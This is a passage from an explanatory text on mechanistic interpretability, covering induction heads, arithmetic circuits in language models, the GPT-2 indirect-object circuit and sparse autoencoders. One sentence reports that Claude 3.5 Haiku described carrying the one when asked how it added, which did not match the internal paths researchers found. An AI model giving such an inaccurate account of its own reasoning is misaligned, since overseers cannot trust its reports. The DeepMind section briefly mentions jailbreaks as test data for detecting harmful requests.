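
The most practical worry is time. AI companies release more capable models every few months, and researchers who work up gradually from small models may still be studying four-layer ones when they urgently need to understand much larger ones. Defenders of small models reply that biology didn't begin with the most complicated organisms. Mendel found rules of inheritance in peas, and researchers try cancer drugs on mice first. But many drugs that work in mice fail in people, so the comparison also supports checking each result on larger models.

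Neel Nanda, who led the original modular-addition study, has warned against skipping that check. In an interview about research methods, he described people who form elegant theories about toy models and write detailed proposals but never plan to test whether their theories hold in a real language model. He called this a crucial mistake and described real models as "messy and ugly and cursed".

### How an induction head works

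An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely.

Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. The mechanism needs a head in each layer. On the sequence A B C A, it works as follows:

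1. A head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at position 2, which already represents B, now also records that A came just before.
2. At position 4, the induction head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, A. It forms its keys from the information that the first head copied, so the key at each position represents the preceding token.
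3. The query matches the key at position 2. The head attends there and copies the token it finds, which raises the logit for B.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Key (the preceding token) | none | A | B | C |
| Does the key match the query, A? | no | yes | no | no |

A single layer can't do this because its keys depend only on the token at each position, not on the one before it. Heads in one-layer models can still copy earlier tokens, but more crudely, without using what followed the current token the last time it appeared.

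To test the explanation, Elhage and colleagues ran the model on random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually go together doesn't help on such a sequence, yet the heads still attended to the right places. They also multiplied weight matrices together to get one table of which tokens each head matches and another of which tokens it promotes. They summarized each table by whether its eigenvalues are positive, and on this measure the induction heads stood out as heads that match identical tokens and copy what they find. Elhage and colleagues considered this strong evidence but not proof, since a table can score well on the measure without copying every token.

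### From two layers to large models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning means using information in the prompt without changing the weights. They measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th, since a model that learns from context should predict later tokens better.

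"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same period, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of the context rose from under 0.22 bits to about 0.58 bits. At 0.58 bits, a model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th.

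Induction heads and in-context learning may appear together because of a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head blend the previous token's key into the current one, which allows a one-layer model to form an induction head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had without the change.

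Predictions of individual words changed as the mechanism implies. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

The strongest evidence came from more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads, which suggested that almost all the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models. They argued that because the measurements changed smoothly from small models to large ones, the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same. They also had to identify induction heads in the largest models by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because tracing the mechanism through the weights was too complicated.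 They called their evidence for the general claim preliminary and indirect.

### Heads that represent the task

The inference from small models to large ones was the weak point. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector head carries information about which task the prompt calls for. For example, a prompt might list ten words with their opposites and then give an eleventh word. To find function vector heads, researchers record each head's average output on such prompts. Then they shuffle the answers, so that the list no longer demonstrates the task, and insert one head's recorded output. If the right answer becomes more likely, that head's output carried information about the task.

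Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores or the highest function vector scores, from 1% to 20% of all heads, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Few heads were in the top 2% on both measures, but heads that scored high on one tended to score fairly high on the other, so they repeated the test while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads still did a great deal of harm. The gap grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

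This only partly contradicts the earlier result, because learning a task from examples is different from predicting the 500th token better than the 50th. On the second measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank with size. Olsson and colleagues had mentioned both definitions of in-context learning and chose the second because it was more general. Yin and Steinhardt think this choice explains most of the disagreement. Their results are still evidence against the common view that induction heads are the main mechanism for learning a task from examples.

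The two kinds of head also seem to be related. In the Pythia models, whose developers published versions saved throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. If so, the mechanisms researchers find in a very small model may be early stages that a larger model later replaces.

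*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same division of labour in three more models: a standard one, one that gained layers during training, and one that ran the same layers repeatedly. Removing function vector heads did more damage to learning from examples, while removing induction heads did more damage to predicting later tokens. The two non-standard models relied more on induction heads than the standard one did, so a mechanism's importance depends on a model's architecture as well as its size.

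### Numbers on a helix

Arithmetic is a more demanding test because researchers had a whole algorithm to look for. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) concluded that language models do ordinary addition with a form of the clock algorithm, which treats numbers as angles on circles. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

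All three represent a number roughly as a point on a generalized helix. One component grows in a straight line with the number, and the others are circles on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100. To add 36 and 59, a model could add their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
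| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last circle is in principle enough to identify a sum below 100, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. The circles with shorter periods place them further apart, as the extra frequencies do in the modular-addition network.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on one sum and replaced its vector for the first number with one for a different number. Inserting the model's actual vector for the new number raised the logit of the new sum's answer by 8.34. A helix fitted to the vectors raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix did less well on some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, so GPT-J probably also represents numbers in other ways.

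In GPT-J, a few attention heads copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't work out how those MLPs combine the two helices into a third, though they suspect it involves the clock's trigonometric identities.

Even the small network probably doesn't use the clock's multiplication, so the evidence from language models is stronger for some method based on circles than for the clock in particular.

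### A collection of simple rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They argued that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each add a little support for the right answer. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to properties such as the first number being even. The model answers 158 because many of these rules raise that number's logit.

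About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for most of the model's performance on one operation. An automated procedure matched 91% of these 3,200 neurons to types of rule that researchers had defined by hand. Removing the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the prompts covered by that type by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy didn't fall further partly because other rules still supported the answer. The attention heads and MLPs in the circuit accounted for 96% of performance, by a measure based on the correct answer's logit, but only on prompts that the model answers correctly.

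The rules and the helix may largely describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2, and one that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a wave of period 10. But Nikankin and colleagues think waves are only part of the mechanism, since many other kinds of rule contribute.

### Six months after August

Calendar questions allow a closer comparison with the small network because they involve modular addition. August is month 8 and 8 + 6 = 14, so six months after August is month 2, February. Llama-3.1-8B also represents the months on a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that it first computes 14 by ordinary base-10 addition and then converts 14 into February, rather than adding the months directly on the circle.

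They showed this by moving activations between prompts at layer 18. When they inserted the activations that encode the sum in "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they inserted activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Inserting activations from questions about months produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. The sums 3 and 15 gave different results, although both correspond to March. If the model had added the months modulo 12, that difference would have been lost by this layer.

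The same 28 MLP neurons in Llama's layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, help add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They form separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group together indicate where the sum falls on a circle of that period. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%. In the calendar and clock questions, about 17 of the 28 multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other. Llama's MLPs, unlike the small network's, have a gate that makes such multiplication easy.

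These groups of neurons are much tidier than most of ARC's 432-parameter network, which gives some support to the idea that large models can be cleaner than small ones. But this is one operation in one layer, and Feucht and colleagues did not work out how the model turns 14 into February, a step where some of its mistakes seem to happen. When the model gave the wrong answer to a question about months, such as which month is twenty months after October, moving the activations into an addition prompt still revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases.

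*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives another reason not to infer an algorithm from a representation. Different language models develop similar periodic representations of numbers, but those representations can do fundamentally different things. In models trained only on addition, the periodic representations appear with some tokenizers (the rules for cutting text into tokens) and not with others. When a whole number is a single token, whether they appear also depends on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights.

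### Two paths in Claude

Anthropic's researchers used a method called circuit tracing to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which doesn't match the paths they had found.

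The last-digit path resembles the circle of period 10. The other path has no counterpart in the modular-addition network, because numbers in modular arithmetic wrap around and so have no fixed size. On a clock with 113 hours, for example, 112 is next to 0.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* where the model had to predict the year. Adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. They have not yet explained how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition. Studying a network trained only on sums could not have revealed this problem, because such a network never has to recognize when addition is needed.

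### What carried over

Of the findings from small models, the components carried over best to larger ones. Heads that behave like induction heads exist in models with 7 billion parameters, and so do circular representations of numbers. Concepts and tools from the small models were useful even where the original conclusions failed. Yin and Steinhardt could measure the limits of induction heads because earlier researchers had defined them precisely enough for others to find and remove. Feucht and colleagues took their starting hypothesis from modular-addition networks, and it was specific enough for an experiment to refute.

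Whole algorithms have not carried over in the same way. Llama-3.1-8B adds months using a different algorithm from the small network's, and the mechanism that explains nearly all in-context learning in a tiny transformer explains much less of it in a large one. The completeness of the small-model explanations has not carried over either. Each account of arithmetic in a language model leaves a central step unexplained or covers only part of the calculation, and none derives the model's accuracy from its weights.

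Researchers who move from one-layer models to two-layer and then four-layer models should therefore not expect to reuse each finished explanation unchanged in the next. ARC's argument for starting small doesn't depend on such reuse. It depends only on the claim that methods that can't fully explain a model with 432 parameters won't fully explain one with 8 billion, and researchers have so far found no evidence against this claim in language models.

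## One sentence pattern in GPT-2: the indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain one behaviour of a language model from input to output, whereas the arithmetic studies took a mechanism from a small network and looked for it in larger ones. The model was GPT-2 small, which has about 117 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary".

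Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. A simple rule solves it: find the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Wang's team generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The average difference was 3.56, which makes "Mary" typically about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of sentences.

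### From the repeated name to the answer

The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy "John" forward to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Look back from the second "John" to the first |
| Induction heads | 4 | Look back from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
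| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

At the second "John", the duplicate token heads and the induction heads both detect that the name has occurred before and where it occurred. An induction head would normally make "went" a more likely next word here, but later heads in this circuit use its output as a pointer to the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not work out how that happens.

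At the final word, "to", the S-inhibition heads pass the information stored at the second "John" to the name movers' queries. The name movers then put most of their attention (59% on average) on "Mary" and copy her name to the output. They will copy almost any name. When the researchers passed a name through these heads' weights, that name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

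The S-inhibition heads send two signals, one for which name to avoid and one for which position to avoid. The researchers separated these by taking the heads' outputs from altered sentences and inserting them into the original. For example, the outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" still mark John as the name to avoid, but they mark the position that Mary occupies in the original.

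| Name signal | Correct position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means the model now prefers "John". Reversing the position is enough to cause this, while reversing the name only weakens the model's preference for the right answer. This is some of the best evidence in the study because it shows both that the heads matter and what information they pass on.

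### Path patching

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output with a technique they introduced, path patching. It measures how much one head directly affects a chosen receiver, such as the logits or another head's query. If a researcher simply changes a head's output, every later head can react, and the result mixes direct and indirect effects. Path patching separates them as follows:

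1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". Record all the activations.
2. Run the original again, but give the head under study its output from the second sentence. Hold every other head at its original output, let the MLPs recompute, and record what the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original once more, changing only the receiver to that recorded value. Let everything after it recompute, and see how far the logit difference moves.

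When the researchers used the logits as the receiver, three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0), the name movers, stood out as helping the right answer. They then used the name movers' queries as the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Using those heads' values as the receiver, they found the duplicate token and induction heads. At each step they also looked at where the new heads attended and devised a test of what they did.

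### Heads that step in and heads that push back

When the researchers knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over in the same run, without retraining, an effect called self-repair. Wang and colleagues selected the eight strongest replacements as backup name movers, using a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. Four behave much like ordinary name movers, and the other four are more varied. The researchers guess that dropout causes self-repair, but they did not test this. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

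Self-repair makes ablation results misleading. Path patching shows that the name movers do most of the copying in the intact model, but ablating them causes only a 5% drop, which makes them look unimportant. Ablation can also overstate a head's importance, since the backup heads look important only after the model is damaged.

The two negative heads copy names as the name movers do, but with the opposite sign, so they reduce the model's confidence in the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss when the model is wrong. Without these heads, the circuit's logit difference rises to 4.07, above the whole model's 3.56, so a faithful account has to include parts that make performance worse. The negative heads also take part in self-repair, since they did less harm once the name movers were gone, and one of them began to help.

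### Faithful, but not complete

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for the circuit. They tested it by replacing the outputs of the heads outside it with averages taken over sentences with three unrelated names. They chose these sentences because averages over ordinary IOI sentences would still have indicated that a name was repeated.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone matches the whole model's performance. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, so it recovered 87% of the performance. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1, so faithfulness alone would favor the cruder explanation.

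The completeness test is meant to detect omissions that the faithfulness test misses. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and needs only one, an explanation that names just one of them is faithful but incomplete. To test for completeness, researchers remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and check that the two still perform alike. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups, but the 13-head circuit did not. When a search procedure chose the heads to remove, however, the gap between circuit and model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the larger circuit did about as badly as the smaller one. Heads outside the circuit must therefore be able to perform much of the task. The sets that the search found contained heads from several groups, and the researchers couldn't interpret them.

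A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. For each head, the researchers found a situation in which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. That is a low threshold, and many heads met it only after the researchers had removed other heads.

They also predicted that if the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas repeating "John" once more lowered it to 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, and that they don't fully understand how the model processes the extra sentence.

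All these tests left the MLP layers running. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little damage, but knocking out all of these later MLPs together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Knocking out only the first MLP had a similar effect. The circuit can't work without the MLPs, and the study doesn't explain what they contribute.

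### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small, reasonable changes. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%. Scores fell when the ablation used activations from one other sentence instead of an average, and when it covered every word position rather than only those outside the circuit. Sentences that introduce John before Mary scored higher than those that introduce Mary first.

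The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are turned into percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentages first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which also gives the lower score on the real data. The circuit matches the model on average, but not on many individual sentences. Scores varied widely from sentence to sentence, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent.

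Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Setting activations to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include whatever supplies it. Replacing them with an average preserves that information, and the circuit only has to choose between names. Neither choice is wrong, but a score means little unless the researcher says which task it measures. Causal scrubbing would be stricter, but Miller and colleagues left it out because it treats every path through the network separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth.

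Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests for three properties that an ideal circuit should have. On a random sentence, the circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as to do worse. Once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's. Finally, every connection in the circuit should matter more than one added at random. Two circuits that researchers had built into networks by hand passed all three tests, but the IOI circuit failed all three. Removing about 20% of its connections had little effect. It was still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, so Wang and colleagues had clearly found connections that matter for the task.

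Shi and colleagues also found that ablation can give absurd results. When they replaced activations with those from an altered sentence, knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the IOI circuit. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

More than one circuit could pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked this in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 different circuits inside it that each gave perfect answers on their own. Each circuit could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

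Starting from the algorithm didn't lead to a single explanation either. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where changing a value had exactly the effect expected from the algorithm. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to the network. Larger networks had more possible explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. More than one circuit remained even when the researchers preferred the smallest.

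These are toy networks, and nobody has counted the alternatives in GPT-2. The "perfect" circuits also only had to give the right answers, a weaker requirement than Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Stricter criteria might therefore eliminate many of the rivals, and the paper suggests requiring an explanation to account for everything it leaves out. It also considers the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation allows prediction and control. That view is reasonable for practical goals but harder to accept for ambitious interpretability, which aims to find the algorithm the network actually runs.

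There is evidence that the circuits discovered in language models are unstable. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, report that small changes to the data or settings of automated methods produce vastly different circuits. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) offers a more stable method but finds that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits. The single circuit that Wang and colleagues found for 15 templates may therefore be a blend of several. A faithfulness score might not reveal this. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on an even mixture of two tasks was faithful to both, although circuits found on either task alone were not faithful to both.

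### The circuit as a benchmark

IOI has become a standard test for methods that find circuits automatically. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) made it one of four tasks in a public benchmark. To reduce the problems with faithfulness, the benchmark fixes the altered sentences that everyone must use, measures circuits at many sizes, and uses two scores. One rewards finding the parts that help with the task, while the other rewards matching the model's behaviour, which includes the effects of parts that hurt, such as the negative heads. Methods that estimate each part's importance from gradients, or that learn which parts to keep, did best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports that combining several methods and discarding parts with unstable effects worked particularly well.

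Agreement on a benchmark isn't enough to establish what a circuit explains. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for IOI and five other tasks from five newer models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With one common method, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, while those that the first method found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

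Much of the overlap between tasks was in the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues had set aside. Circuits made of single MLP neurons were more specific to their tasks, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. The original circuit came from a different model and has a tested role for most of its heads, so Li and Subramani's results don't refute it. But they show that a list of important parts, which is all an automated method usually provides, can contain very little information about how a model does a particular task.

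The field's reliance on one example has risks. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) offer 13 discovery methods in their software package, *CircuitKIT*, but have so far validated seven of them only on IOI in GPT-2 small. The circuit is also now so well known that an AI agent that appears to discover it may be repeating published work from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads and cites the published work, though it credits Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

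### The cost of one behaviour

Five researchers produced the original explanation, largely by hand, and said they had skipped some checks for lack of time. Four years later, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls it the standard for manual circuit tracing and describes such work as labour-intensive. Much of the later work tested how far the explanation could be trusted.

The 26 heads hold roughly 5 million parameters, about 4% of GPT-2 small. Even 4% overstates how much of the model the study explains, because it covers what those heads do in only one kind of sentence, and many of them are also active on other text. The name movers, for instance, help continue repeated sequences of random tokens. The MLPs, which hold nearly half of the model's parameters, remain unexplained even for this kind of sentence.

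Some of the work carries over to other models. According to Sun and Toneva, earlier studies found the same IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, and a different one shared across the Pythia models. When they compared the models' internal representations, the results mostly fit this pattern, with an average similarity of 0.73 or more within each family and 0.13 between the two. A researcher might therefore be able to explain a behaviour in a small model and reuse the explanation for larger models in the same family, but would have to start again for another family, and for every other behaviour.

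## Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing in large models

Wang and colleagues' circuit consists of whole attention heads and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. Superposition makes MLP neurons hard to interpret one at a time. Since 2023, much of the field has tried to get around this by training a second network to imitate part of the model using units that are easier to interpret. Researchers can train this replacement network once and use it on any prompt, instead of starting again for every behaviour. But they are interpreting an imitation, so their explanations can be wrong wherever it differs from the model.

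### Rebuilding activations from a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds the activations at one point in a model from a few entries in a large dictionary. Each entry is a direction among the activations. If h is the list of activations, the SAE computes:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

The first line turns h into a longer list, z, which gives the strength of each dictionary entry. The second line multiplies each entry's direction (a column of W_out) by its strength and adds up the results to get the reconstruction, ĥ. One SAE for GPT-2 has 24,576 entries for 768 activations. Training minimizes this loss over a large amount of text:

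‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer, without using fewer entries.

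Suppose an SAE's dictionary contains exactly the three arrows from the earlier example, which stored three features in two dimensions. Each dictionary entry then corresponds to a single feature, unlike the two original neurons. When only the first feature is active, the stored point is (1, 0), and the SAE assigns strengths of 1, 0 and 0 and reconstructs the point perfectly. When the first two features are both active, the stored point is (0.5, 0.87). The SAE assigns strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the reconstruction is (0.25, 0.43), half the size it should be.

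The penalty also makes the strength too low in the easy case. If the correct strength is 1, the loss at strength z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE gives 0.9. Later designs avoid this shrinkage. A top-k SAE keeps the k strongest entries and sets the rest to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE leaves a strength unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold.

Training doesn't assign meanings to the entries, so to interpret one, researchers collect the passages of text where it is most active and look for what they have in common, usually with the help of a language model.

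The method builds on decades of research in neuroscience and signal processing. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic used it on small language models, as did Cunningham and colleagues. Both teams found features that were easier to interpret than single neurons. Barez and colleagues write that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of parameters. Anthropic's Templeton and colleagues extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Leo Gao's team at OpenAI trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4. Listing everything a large model represents began to look possible.

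### Dictionaries that depend on the training run

An SAE's dictionary of features depends too much on how researchers trained the SAE. When they train a larger SAE on the same activations, some entries split. An entry for the word "bank" may split usefully into one for river banks and one for investment banks, or it may split into several entries that respond to the word in any context. No dictionary size is obviously the right one.

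Entries can also absorb one another. In an example from Barez and colleagues, an entry for words starting with S fails to activate on "short" because a separate entry for "short" includes part of the "starts with S" direction. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If the two directions are perpendicular and each should have strength 1, the penalty for using both entries is 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them can produce the same sum at a strength of √2, with a penalty of about 1.41λ. As a result, someone who relies on the "starts with S" entry will miss some words that start with S.

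The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features stay the same when researchers retrain an SAE with a different seed. Frequent features with clear meanings tend to be stable, while rare ones vary a lot, which makes it harder to find rare but dangerous behaviour. In a poorly tuned SAE, between 10% and 50% of the features almost never activate.

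Readable entries and high interpretability scores also don't by themselves establish that an SAE has found concepts the model learned. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites earlier research in which SAEs for language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, got interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs for trained models.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

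There is no list of a language model's true features to check an SAE against, so in 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. If an SAE has found the concepts a model uses, a few of its entries should be enough to recognize harmful requests, including unfamiliar kinds.

They compared SAEs with linear probes on the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the model's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind and 3,850 examples from other datasets.

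To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. They also disguised harmless requests as harmful ones, for instance by asking how many words a harmful request contains. The third set used jailbreaks and disguises that didn't appear in training.

The score in this test is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request ranks above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The researchers also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction to see whether it had lost any relevant information:

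| | Training data | New data of the same kind | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the probe on the model's activations | 1.0 | 1.0 | above 0.999 |
| Drop when the probe reads the reconstruction | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| The same, after further SAE training on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The best single SAE entry couldn't fit the training data. A combination of about 20 entries did well on familiar data but clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar data, where Smith and colleagues had expected SAEs to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

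The researchers aren't sure why. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Or the SAE may have missed some of the relevant directions. The drop on reconstructed activations somewhat supports the second explanation, because it means the SAE discarded task-relevant information that was present in the model.

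Other researchers got similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that SAEs occasionally beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a collection of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. Partly because of such results, DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority.

### The case for SAEs as tools of discovery

An SAE needs no labels, so it can find concepts nobody was looking for, whereas a probe can only find a concept that somebody has already thought of and labelled. Barez and colleagues recommend SAEs for exploration, and probes or other supervised methods when the concept is known in advance.

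Smith and colleagues found that one of the best entries for separating their harmful requests from their harmless ones responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by checking the punctuation. They removed this and other accidental differences, which probably helped the probes in the final comparison. They doubted they would have noticed the problem using probes alone, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports finding similar flaws in datasets with simple methods, such as looking at the texts that most strongly activate a probe.

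*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious vision of SAEs, but that this is different from believing current SAEs are great. The argument that SAEs are useful for discovery is stronger for ambitious interpretability than for monitoring, because nobody could write labels in advance for everything a model represents. But a complete explanation needs a complete dictionary, and the information lost in DeepMind's test suggests that current dictionaries have gaps.

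### Imitating an MLP layer

An SAE describes the activations at one point but not the calculation that produced them. A transcoder uses nearly the same formula to imitate a calculation:

z = ReLU(W_in h_before + b_in)

ĥ_after = W_out z + b_out

Here h_before is the input to an MLP layer and h_after is its output. The transcoder learns to predict h_after from h_before using a small number of active features. Each feature therefore reads from one direction and writes to another, so a researcher can calculate how much it contributes to a later feature.

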